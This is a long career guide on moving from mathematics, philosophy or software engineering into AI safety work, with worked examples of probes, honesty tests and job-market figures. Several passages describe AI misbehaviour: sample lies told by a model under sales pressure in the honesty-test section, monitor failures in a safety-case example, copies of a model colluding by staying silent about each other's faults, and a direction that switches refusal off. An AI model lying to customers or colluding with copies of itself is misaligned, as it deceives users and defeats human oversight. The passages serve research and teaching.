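A standard experiment in interpretability shows how researchers combine mathematics and engineering. A language model turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers look for directions in activation space that correspond to concepts. One tool is a linear probe, a simple formula used to predict a concept from an activation.

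Levine uses the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". The next word should be "are", not "is", because the subject is plural. A researcher might want to know whether the model still has the information that the subject is plural when it reaches "table".

The first step is experimental design. The researcher writes 1,000 such openings, half of them with a plural subject. The second noun has to be singular or plural independently of the subject, so the list needs "the keys on the table", "the keys on the tables", "the key on the table" and "the key on the tables". Otherwise the probe might detect whether the nearest noun is plural instead of whether the subject is.

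The next step is engineering. The researcher loads an open-weight model, runs every opening through it and saves the activation at the last word, which might be a list of 4,096 numbers. Software pads short sentences with filler so that it can process them together with longer ones, and a typical bug is to save the activation for the filler instead of the last word. The program raises no error, but the probe does badly, so the model seems not to keep track of the subject.

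Finding the direction is linear algebra. The simplest method uses the average activation for plural subjects, μ₁, and for singular subjects, μ₀:

- direction: w = μ₁ − μ₀
- score of an activation h: w · h
- threshold: c = w · (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

If activations had only two numbers, the averages might be μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 2). The direction is then (2, −1) and the threshold is 2.5. A new activation of (2, 1) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the subject as plural.

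Checking the probe takes statistics. When activations have more dimensions than there are sentences, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the sentences were labelled plural at random. Perfect accuracy on the sentences used to find the direction is therefore no evidence that the probe has detected plurality. Marta would see this at once, but someone who learned probing from a tutorial might not. The researcher should find the direction with 800 sentences and test it on the other 200, which should contain different nouns. If the probe gets 190 of them right, its accuracy is 95%, give or take about three percentage points.

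Levine warns that even an accurate probe shows only a correlation. The model may contain the information without using it. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher changes the activation along the direction w to the value it has in a singular sentence and checks whether "is" becomes more likely as the next word. The formula for this change takes one line, but applying it to a running model at the right layer and word also requires engineering.

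Nearly all the mathematics here is undergraduate material, so Marta's ten years of research in topology would give her little advantage over Ines. That experience might help with a subtler problem. Researchers often use one direction both as a probe to detect a concept and to steer the model by adding it to the activations, but a probe and a steering direction are different kinds of mathematical object. Suppose both are (2, −1), and somebody multiplies the first number in every activation by 10 and makes the next layer divide it by 10. The model behaves as before, but the direction to add is now (20, −1), while the probe that gives the old scores is (0.2, −1), so the two no longer point the same way. Park, Choe and Veitch, whose work Levine describes, looked for a way of measuring angles that would connect the two properly.

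Practical work can often go ahead without knowing why a result holds. Arditi and colleagues found that in several chat models, a single direction in the model's activations predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and that adding or subtracting this direction turns refusal on or off. A good engineer could have run that experiment without asking why the same direction both predicts and controls refusal.

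### Which mathematicians and physicists get in?

Anthropic has become more open to applicants from mathematics and physics. For its first fellowship, which had 10 to 15 places and a January 2025 deadline, it looked for a strong background in computer science, machine learning or a related field. Its selection criteria included strong experience in machine learning, software engineering or AI research, though it encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every criterion. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, Anthropic listed mathematics and physics among the suitable backgrounds and treated machine-learning projects as a plus. It now requires no machine-learning experience and reports that fellows from both subjects have been successful.

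Anthropic does want fellows who code well in Python, can debug and can make progress on ambiguous problems. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students, describes strong Python as the main technical requirement. So Anthropic no longer requires machine learning, but it still requires the skills that Marta lacks.

More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, but Anthropic gives no success rates by subject. Its statement would be true whether five of 20 mathematicians who applied got in or five of 1,000, so it doesn't show how good a mathematician's chances are.

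Some people trained in mathematics have moved into AI safety research. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes an Oxford mathematics undergraduate who tests models for misaligned behaviour with researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* includes a doctoral student with a background in pure mathematics who works on reinforcement learning and tries to extract the implicit beliefs of AI agents. Neither programme publishes profiles of the mathematicians it rejected, so these examples don't show how often the move succeeds.

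Some well-known moves into AI safety are weak evidence of whether training in mathematics or physics transfers to experiments. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, has a doctorate in physics. He told Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that he had also run a university EA group for three or four years. After participating in the five-person MATS pilot, he advised the organisers based on that experience, and they invited him to help run the next round. He thinks his PhD helped him with funders, but he became a manager partly because he wanted to work with people more than research allowed.

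Physicists also have a well-known precedent in machine learning. In 2020 an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had both trained as theoretical physicists, published its work on scaling laws. The team found that a language model's prediction error falls by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the model's size. Physicists look for laws of this form in many other systems. Anthropic, which lists scaling laws among its team's earlier work, says AI research has as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. But few people had trained large language models in 2020, so a physicist was competing with far fewer experienced applicants than today.

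### Posts that use the mathematics directly

80,000 Hours has long encouraged people with a very strong mathematics background to work on theory instead of experiments. Mathematicians and physicists are recruited into two areas of theory besides ARC's work on explaining the outputs of neural networks.

Singular learning theory studies which of many possible solutions a network learns. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and in a large network, a huge number of parameter settings fit the training data equally well. Some of these settings may lead to very different behavior after release.

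The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast the region of parameter settings with an error below ε shrinks as ε gets smaller. For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², the settings with an error below 0.0001 form a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If its error is a²b², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 has zero error, and the settings with an error below 0.0001 cover an area of about 0.22, some 700 times as much. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the area is proportional to ε^λ, with λ = 1 in the first case and λ = ½ in the second.

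As Levine explains, Watanabe proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner will have an expected error on new data of about λ/n after n examples. Solutions with a small λ therefore generalise better, and the learner increasingly favours them. Computing λ exactly requires algebraic geometry, and estimating it for a large network requires sampling methods related to ones used in statistical physics. The theory's main weakness is that developers train networks by gradient descent, which is not Bayesian. Researchers don't yet know whether the theory predicts what gradient descent will find.

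Agent foundations is more abstract. Researchers in this area try to define goals, beliefs and cooperation precisely enough to prove things about any agent. One result is that two programs will cooperate if they can read each other's source code and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and this fact is itself provable. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

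Mathematicians disagree about how much such work can achieve. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post about colleagues who fear for their jobs, called many of these problems ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen concedes that his team's research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon.

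There are still few theory jobs. In April 2026 Timaeus, a non-profit of about 20 people that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, was hiring three research scientists and one engineer. It described three kinds of scientist. The theorist should have a graduate degree in a subject such as mathematics or mathematical physics, and programming is only a plus. The experimentalist has to be good at PyTorch and scale experiments up to models with more than ten billion parameters, and the statistician needs deep expertise in sampling methods. Timaeus wants all of them, even the theorist, to understand the fundamentals of machine learning deeply.

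The biggest new employer is Resolution, a non-profit that researchers from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute founded in 2026. Co-founder Daniel Murfet had earlier left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

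Those posts include engineers and operations staff, and some will go to people who already work at Timaeus. Resolution also has no plans to recruit researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and it acknowledges that this may hurt them. Its agent foundations team has five named members and will hire more experienced researchers before any interns or juniors, according to Gillen. 687 people chose the theory track when they applied to MATS for summer 2026. Even if Resolution reaches 80 staff and half of them are theorists, it would have one theory post for every 17 of those applicants.

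Training places are easier to find. Iliad runs a four-week course that resembles ARENA but has more mathematics and less coding. It selects for excellence in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, but the required background may be more modest than that suggests. An Iliad organiser told one applicant that two calculus courses, one probability course, and self-taught linear algebra and real analysis would probably have been enough for the April 2026 course. Later that year Iliad added three cohorts of its research fellowship, citing the number and quality of its applicants.

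Other programmes are aimed at researchers who already have an academic career. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* offered mathematicians and physicists six weeks of work on a research proposal and a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. People who only want to try the subject have had shorter options, including the weekend hackathon in Apart Research's *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*. The only job among these is a postdoctoral post for 2026, which the research organisation PrincInt, formerly called PIBBSS, advertised at CAD 70,000 to 90,000 a year. The role involves applying methods from physics, such as mean field theory, to the inner workings of networks.

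### What is mathematical skill worth when AI proves theorems?

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous question about arrangements of points in the plane, and further results followed over the summer. In July the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* that AI would "very shortly" become superhuman at what professional mathematicians do. If he is right, the ability to prove hard theorems will soon stop being scarce, and employers will have less reason to pay for it.

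Many mathematicians expect people to keep the more creative part of the work. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal at the same congress, thinks humans will come up with new theories and AI will fill in the technical details. Andreas Thom, who helped simplify one of OpenAI's proofs, told The Washington Post (*This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*, 2026) that the new concepts had emerged when people engaged with the proof. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* went further in August, describing AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. AI systems have proved much harder results since then, so that argument is now much weaker.

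Tsimerman doubts that inventing theories will stay a human speciality. He points out that people once said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would manage contest problems but not research. Levine's experience partly supports this view. One night in July 2026, a Claude model wrote about 200 pages of open problems for his project while he slept. A GPT model that checked the problems found a gap in the published proof of a theorem about cooperating programs, and the theorem's author corrected the proof.

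Employers of theorists think AI has made judgement a more important mathematical skill. At Timaeus, AI assistants already do calculations, run experiments and write code, and the main bottleneck is checking their work. It therefore values people who have supervised graduate students and can quickly judge work they didn't produce. Resolution argued that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that AI did not yet have the best researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving. Both organisations have an interest in this view, because they are trying to recruit mathematicians and raise money for theory.

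It still deserves to be taken seriously, because a computer can check that a proof is correct, but somebody has to decide whether the theorem is the right one. Levine gives an example in which an AI tool produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. That mistake could be dangerous in AI safety, since a company might release a model because of a theorem whose assumptions don't hold for that model. Future AI systems may become good at catching such errors, but a company would need some way to know that they had.

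Competition for theory jobs is likely to increase. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that colleagues who used to stare incredulously when the author explained the risks of AI now also ask what they should do. Some senior mathematicians have gone to AI companies, in the author's view without considering those risks at all. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post that perhaps mathematics as a field should consider moving into AI safety.

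If checking and directing AI's work becomes the main job, experienced mathematicians will benefit most. Marta could plausibly compete for a theory post. A recent topology graduate would have a much harder time, and would probably do better to learn Python and apply for a fellowship.

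## Which technical roles can philosophy graduates fill?

Philosophy graduates can help decide how an AI model should behave and test whether it behaves that way, and AI companies have hired philosophers for this work. But most of the job adverts also ask for programming, and the philosophers in the best-known posts had doctorates or academic careers first.

### Writing the rules for a model

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document called a constitution, which describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have. The philosophers Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith helped write it.

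Suppose the constitution requires the model to respect people's right to make their own decisions, and a user with diabetes wants help to fast for a week. An author has to decide whether the model should refuse, help without comment, or explain the danger and then help. The author then tries cases that differ in a single detail, such as a user who is fifteen. If the wording gives a bad answer in one case, the author changes it and rechecks the earlier cases. Philosophers test definitions in much the same way. Other staff turn the cases into training examples and check whether the trained model behaves as intended.

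In 2025 Anthropic advertised for a Model Behavior Architect to do much of this. The job was to look for the model's poor judgement in conversations, produce training data to correct it, and write tests of honesty, character and ethics. Anthropic asked for a background in philosophy, psychology, data science or a related field, and only basic Python, but also for experience in fine-tuning language models (training them further on chosen examples), which few philosophy degrees provide. The salary was $280,000 to $425,000.

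Anthropic's *Cross-functional Prompt Engineer* writes the standing instructions that Claude receives in each product, and leads the response to problems such as Claude starting to flatter users. The company will consider exceptional prompt writers who are less comfortable with coding, but they still need to know basic Python and be able to navigate unfamiliar code. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* decides how models should behave in risky or ambiguous situations, and the company wants somebody who can "reason from first principles".

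### Turning honesty into a test

The question of whether a model is honest is too vague to test as it stands. For example, a phone company might use a model to answer its customers and tell it to be positive about the products. A customer might then ask whether she can take a certain phone swimming, when the manual, which the model can read, states that the phone is not waterproof.

The tester first needs a definition that separates honesty from accuracy, because a model that repeats an error in the manual has made a mistake but hasn't lied. A workable definition is that a model lies when it sincerely asserts something it believes to be false. "Sincerely" excludes a villain's lines in a story the user asked for. The model's statement here still counts as sincere, because the customer never agreed to any fiction.

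"Believes" is harder, since philosophers disagree about whether models have beliefs at all. The tester can use a stand-in for belief: what the model says when nothing pushes it towards either answer. She asks the question in five wordings, without the sales instruction, and counts an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it at least four times. The MASK benchmark, a 2025 test of honesty, also compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers in neutral conditions.

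She then writes 200 cases about phones, loans, holidays and so on. Besides the neutral wordings, each case has a version with the sales instruction and a control in which the truth suits the company, because the phone really is waterproof. The control catches a model that has merely learned to run products down. She also needs rules for sorting the answers:

- "No, keep it away from water" is honest.
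- "I can't advise on that" is evasive.
- "Lots of our customers take it to the beach" is misleading, even if it is true.
- "Yes, it's fine for swimming" is a lie.

The last decision is how to score them. Suppose two models each have a stable belief in 160 of the 200 cases, and both answer under pressure. An honest answer earns one point, an evasive answer half a point, and any other answer nothing. The score is the total divided by 160.

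| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 96 | 36 |
| Evasive | 32 | 120 |
| Misleading | 16 | 0 |
| Lie | 16 | 4 |
| Share of answers that are lies | 10% | 2.5% |
| Score | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Model B seldom lies because it seldom tells the customer anything. It has a smaller share of lies but a lower score. If an evasive answer earned more than about 0.68 points instead of 0.5, model B would have the higher score. The tester can't determine by experiment how much an evasive answer is worth.

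Her view of ethics affects the choice. In an interview carried by the radio station WEKU (2026), the journalist Benjamin Sutherland connected Claude's emphasis on honesty with deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences. A deontologist might report only the share of lies. Someone who judges acts by their results would give more weight to a lie about a drug dose than to one about a phone, and might excuse a lie that saved a life.

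Engineering begins once the definition, sorting rules and scoring rule are written down. Each case needs seven questions, so the tester has to ask each model 1,400 questions. A philosopher who knows basic Python could do this. She would probably use another model to sort the answers, and she should check a sample of its labels against her own. She also needs to know some statistics, because with 160 cases a lie rate of 10% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

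Running the test throughout a model's training takes much more engineering. An Anthropic role in model evaluations covers everything from "defining what to measure" to running tests on models that are still in training. It also includes building the platform that runs hundreds of such tests.

A model that lies about a subject even when nobody pressures it would pass the test, because the test uses the model's usual answer to measure its belief. A philosopher should notice this gap, but closing it might require a linear probe or some other way of examining the model's internals, which needs an engineer.

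### Welfare, safety arguments and decision theory

Researchers on model welfare ask whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and what developers should do if they might. A model's statement that it is distressed is weak evidence of distress, because its training data contain many similar statements by people. To test such reports, a researcher could change something inside the model, ask it what has changed, and check whether its answers are correct more often than chance.

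Anthropic's advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare* lists possible projects on the reliability of such reports and on ways for the company to make promises that a model could verify. Familiarity with moral philosophy is a plus, but the advert says this "will not substitute for technical research engineering skills". The team at Eleos AI, a non-profit that works on the same questions, includes the philosophers Robert Long and Patrick Butlin.

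Philosophers also analyse threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could cause harm, and safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a company has two monitors that each miss one attack in ten, and it concludes that only one attack in a hundred will get past both. This is correct only if the monitors' mistakes are independent. If both monitors are versions of the same model, they may miss the same attacks, and as many as one in ten could get through. A philosopher could find the assumption of independence by reading the argument, but somebody has to run both monitors on the same attacks to measure how often both miss the same one.

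Anthropic includes safety cases in its alignment job and holds all interviews for that job in Python (*Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, 2026). A copy of the advert went up on 30 June 2026, so it is fairly current.

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, bears on whether copies of a model would check each other properly. Suppose two copies review each other's work, and each can report the other's faults or stay silent. If both stay silent, each gets 3 points of reward, and if both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

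Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Whatever the other copy does, reporting earns one more point, so each copy should report. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. A copy that stays silent has good evidence that the other will too. If p is the probability that both make the same choice, the expected rewards are:

- staying silent: 3p
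- reporting: p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Staying silent is better whenever p is above two-thirds, and p may be close to 1 for two copies of the same model. A company that relies on copies of a model to supervise each other would therefore want to know how the model reasons about such choices.

Decision theory requires probability and logic, while finding out how real models choose requires experiments. No employer asks for decision theory in the adverts described here. The natural employers for this work are universities and groups that study agent foundations, such as Resolution's small team.

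### How philosophers got these jobs

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. One of his early projects during his trial at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was about campaigns for cage-free eggs, he recounts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He joined full time in 2019 and later led a team that studied how soon very powerful AI might arrive, how fast it would improve, how much it would change the world and how it could lead to catastrophe. He wrote reports on AI systems that seek power or scheme against their makers. He left for Anthropic in November 2025, partly to see first-hand the companies he had been writing about. In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, he said he had helped write Claude's constitution.

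Askell also has a philosophy doctorate, from New York University, and worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic. In July 2026 Harvey Lederman announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". He was on leave from the University of Texas and planned to keep teaching at New York University.

Iason Gabriel was a 33-year-old political philosopher at Oxford in 2017 when a friend told him to apply to DeepMind (Baird, 2026, *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*). For a time he was the only philosopher at any leading AI company, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, and his job was to anticipate the ethical consequences of what his colleagues were building. Henry Shevlin, who had been at Cambridge since 2017 and was associate director of a research centre on AI, joined him at DeepMind in May 2026 with the job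 title "Philosopher". Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reports that Shevlin will work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks.

It is hard to tell how much coding or statistics these people needed. The clearest first-hand account comes from Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who does only light consultancy for AI firms. He gives a model a moral dilemma, presses on the weak points in its answer and writes up how well it reasoned. He described the programming as "completely beyond me" in a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), a list kept by a news site for philosophers. Another commenter, who was about to finish a doctorate in AI ethics and governance, had found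 that most jobs at AI companies require hands-on programming.

Hardly any of these people went straight from a degree to an AI company. A Daily Nous reader complained that "The Revenge of the Philosophy Major", a July 2026 New York Times article, seemed to be about undergraduates but took its examples from people with doctorates. Shevlin's appointment is likewise weak evidence of the chances of someone with only a bachelor's degree in philosophy.

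Fellowships have helped some philosophers into the field. Long was at the Center for AI Safety, which ran a fellowship for philosophers in 2023, and now directs Eleos AI. Paul de Font-Reaulx, a graduate student in philosophy, has held a fellowship on AI from the Future of Life Foundation. Two examples are too few to tell how often such fellowships lead to jobs, and the organisers would have to report outcomes for all their fellows. Philosophers can also apply for the Anthropic fellowship, but they need strong Python skills, as mathematicians do.

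### How many posts are there?

Nobody has published a count of the philosophers AI companies have hired. In June 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it a great time for philosophers and said the company had "just hired a whole bunch of them", according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). The philosopher Luciano Floridi told The Economist that philosophy departments were "haemorrhaging" staff. Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026) calls Floridi's claim nonsense, asks for figures, and points out that there are still far more philosophy PhDs than jobs. Daily Nous's introduction to Kagan's guest post *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake* responds "Sort of" to the news that AI companies are hiring philosophers.

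The Daily Nous list gives a rough minimum, since it depends on whom its readers know and surely misses people. The post names 13 people, five of them at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. Commenters add about twenty more, including a chip modeller, a lawyer and the chief executive of Palantir, who have little to do with AI safety.

Even if it caught only one in five of these posts, there would be about 65 in total, most of them already filled. American universities alone award several thousand philosophy degrees a year. If one graduate in fifty wanted this kind of work, there would be roughly a hundred new candidates a year, not counting those from other countries or older philosophers who want to move into the field. Competition may therefore be strong even though philosophy ranks only fifth among subjects in the EA movement.

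The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026) repeats The Economist's report that AI companies sometimes make offers before graduation, and that philosophy graduates had lower unemployment than computer science graduates in 2024. The unemployment figure is weak evidence of demand from AI companies, because a few dozen jobs can't noticeably change a national rate and several of the best-known appointments came after 2024.

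Universities may offer more openings than companies do. Lassiter's *AI in the Philosophy Job Market* found that the share of adverts mentioning AI or related terms on the main English-language board for academic philosophy jobs rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025. Junior posts have made up more than half of these adverts since 2015. The counts could be off by 10% to 15% in any year, but that is too small to explain the rise. Many of the posts are unrelated to preventing serious harm from AI, but they let a philosopher work on models' honesty or moral status without passing a coding interview.

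### Is conceptual work neglected or overrated?

One argument for hiring more philosophers is that experiments are getting easier to run. If AI agents can build and run the honesty test in an afternoon, choosing the definition of honesty becomes a larger share of the work, and a bad definition can spoil many more experiments. Employers who expect Connectors to become more valuable reason similarly.

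The argument is weaker if AI becomes good at philosophy too. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check an argument about what counts as a lie. This may slow AI's progress in philosophy, because developers can't easily reward correct answers. It also makes it hard for employers to tell a good philosopher from a persuasive one. The University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026) quotes Oisín Keohane, who teaches philosophy there, as saying that "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it".

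Carlsmith considers the objection that writing better constitutions would do little to prevent an AI catastrophe, because most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions. In one version, a rule against taking over the world is easy to write but hard to make a model follow. In another, the rule is also hard to write, since a model might follow its wording to a disastrous result, but developers are on course to fail to make models obey before that matters. Carlsmith gives both versions some weight but finds the first more convincing.

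He still thinks the work is worth trying. An obedient model could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were subtly wrong, and some behavior is neither clearly obedient nor clearly defiant. The document's content also affects other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. The objection applies much less to honesty tests and threat model analysis, because these help researchers find out whether a model disobeys.

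A more practical reason for scepticism is that employers, judging by their adverts, mostly want people who can also build things. An Anthropic team that trains models for better moral reasoning, honesty and character held all its interviews in Python and had filled its posts for 2025. OpenAI asks for at least five years of research engineering for a post on how models reason about values and ethics. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Personality and Model Behavior* post is for experts in fields such as reinforcement learning. For its *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* post (2026), Google DeepMind accepts a doctorate in philosophy, but also requires two years of research in machine learning or AI and two years in an area such as law, economics or human relationships with AI.

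| Post | Work | Technical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Model Behavior Architect | Improve and test Claude's judgement | Basic Python, experience in fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, Cross-functional Prompt Engineer | Write Claude's standing instructions | Basic Python, finding one's way in unfamiliar code |
| Anthropic, Alignment Finetuning | Train models for moral reasoning and honesty | All interviews in Python |
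| Anthropic, Model Welfare | Study models' possible interests | Significant engineering experience |
| OpenAI, reasoning about values | Improve models' moral reasoning | Five or more years of research engineering |
| Google DeepMind, Post-AGI Research | Study AGI's effects on society | Two years of machine-learning or AI research |

All six jobs involve questions that philosophers study, but basic Python is enough for only the first two. For the other four, a philosophy graduate would compete with engineers or AI researchers who have read some ethics. The adverts may understate the demand for senior philosophers, since a company can create a post for a particular person, but that is little help to recent graduates.

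Conceptual work is easiest to defend to an employer when it changes a measurement. The tester in the honesty example can show that two reasonable scoring rules rank the same models in opposite orders, and anyone with the answers can check her calculations. Showing that a paragraph in a constitution made a future model safer will be much harder.

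## Where do general software engineers and policy specialists fit?

Software engineers can already program, which many philosophers and mathematicians can't do well enough to get technical jobs. The easiest way for engineers to enter AI safety is to build tools for researchers, because running experiments also requires some knowledge of how models train and a tolerance for unclear results. In policy work, employers often see candidates who are technically strong but know little about government.

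### From product work to research

Suppose an engineer named Tomasz has written payment software for a bank for eight years. His manager asks for a feature that lets customers pay in instalments. Tomasz and his manager can agree beforehand what counts as finished, automated tests check that every instalment is correct, and the code may stay in use for a decade.

On a safety team, his first task might be a variant of Marta's experiment, testing whether training a model to cheat at programming also makes it lie more. Nobody can tell him exactly what to build, because the team hasn't decided which kinds of lie to look for. He trains a model, asks it and an unmodified copy 200 questions each, and finds that they lie in 12% and 9% of their answers. The margin of error on that three-point difference is about six points, so the difference could easily be chance. With 3,000 questions each, the margin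 would shrink to about 1.5 points. If the difference then disappears, he will delete most of the code, and any effort he put into making it last will be wasted.

Tomasz also needs to know something about training. If the retrained model gives garbled answers, a machine-learning engineer would suspect that each training step changed the parameters too much and damaged the model's general abilities, or that the questions aren't in the format the model learned to expect. Tomasz might instead spend days looking for an ordinary bug in his program.

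### Jobs that need little machine learning

BlueDot's guide for experienced engineers describes a lot of work that requires only the basics of machine learning. An engineer might scale an experiment from 1,000 examples to millions, or get three times as much work out of the same machines by keeping the processors busy 90% of the time instead of 30%. Another might fix a test that keeps failing overnight because an AI company's server doesn't reply in time. Engineers can usually get the context they need by asking the researchers, but they would need far more expertise to design new training methods or lead a research direction.

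The AI Security Institute's software engineers do this kind of work, and the institute considers applicants from junior to senior level. This makes the role unusually accessible in a field with few entry-level jobs.

Software engineers can also work in security. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* post, which closed to applicants in July 2026, was for a strong software engineer who "thinks adversarially", not necessarily a security specialist. The person hired would spend at least the first year on the institute's own systems, for example making sure researchers who set up a new test get a secure environment by default. A practical understanding of AI risks was desirable but not required.

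AI companies advertise heavily for information security, so there may be more openings in security than in research engineering, though the companies may want more specialised people than the institute does. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for AI security, and suggests that the value of starting more depends on how AI models' hacking skills change the profession.

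Tomasz seems suited to product safety, though AI companies mostly fill those jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. He could take an ordinary engineering job at such a company and try to move to safety later. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* similarly suggests that people early in their careers take a less than ideal role at an ideal organisation. But Tomasz might spend years making models more capable and never get onto the safety team.

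### How engineers have fared

The engineers who describe their career changes online found tool-building the most familiar part. In *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, a former iPhone software engineer describes adding a test of models' moral reasoning to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing program. The project took less than three weeks, even though the engineer was using Python instead of Swift and working with the coding agent Claude Code for the first time. Working to a specification and writing thorough tests felt closer to the old job than anything else in the career change. The engineer was less sure that the work had much impact.

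*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes how another engineer first spent time at MATS improving their mathematics in the hope of solving alignment, before accepting that this kind of theory was not their comparative advantage. Knowing that at least one AI company took model evaluations very seriously could have changed the engineer's plans.

Deco had set aside twelve months for a career change and had doubts while applying to a three-month research programme. The programme valued Deco's software background, but Deco most needed to develop machine-learning skills. An organisation short of engineers has good reason to give newcomers work they can already do, but that work may not bring them any closer to designing experiments.

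Estimates differ on how long the change takes. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells people to expect to spend about a year job hunting and learning subjects such as PyTorch and linear algebra, and to make sure they can afford it. BlueDot tells engineers to start applying now. The advice probably differs because the jobs are different. Tomasz could improve a testing program next month, but would need longer to run the experiment on lying by himself. BlueDot's guide is written for graduates of its own course, and its author works in neither engineering nor safety research, though seven people gave feedback on it.

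These few accounts can't show how often engineers succeed. People who try for a year and go back to their old jobs have less reason to write about it.

### What AI coding tools change

AI now does much of the work that general software engineers used to do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which covers the company's stock-market prospectus, gives a figure of over 90% for September.

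The amount of code per engineer has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In the third quarter, the daily average per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Some of that jump may come from the switch from a typical engineer to an average, which a few people running many agents could raise a lot. Neither figure measures productivity. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain. In its March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI multiplied their output by about four.

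The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 thought experienced engineers gained far more from these tools than juniors did. Suppose an agent writes a program that keeps all of a model's answers in memory, so it works for 1,000 questions but crashes at a million. Tomasz would probably notice the problem when he read the code and tell the agent to save the answers as it goes. A recent graduate might accept the program because it passed its first test. The interviewees said juniors often produce tangled code this way, and someone later has to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

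Part of that argument has since weakened. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. If agents stop making design mistakes, the ability to spot those mistakes will be worth less. Reviewing could still be a bottleneck because agents can write code faster than people can read it, but Anthropic has automated some of the reviewing too. It estimates that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website.

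The experiments are also becoming easier to automate. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored the results by how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor (0%) and a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

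That is bad news for Owen, whose projects so far have all answered somebody else's question. Employers say they will pay for research taste instead, but that may not remain a human speciality either. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had models propose the next step. Another model, which was shown how each session ended, compared these proposals with what the researchers did. It judged the AI's proposal better in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human chose badly, the improvement between models is more informative than how they compared with the researchers.

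### Can people who aren't engineers run the experiments?

If agents write the code, a philosopher or lawyer might be able to run a safety experiment without an engineer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, gives some support to this idea. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations were verified successes, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers.

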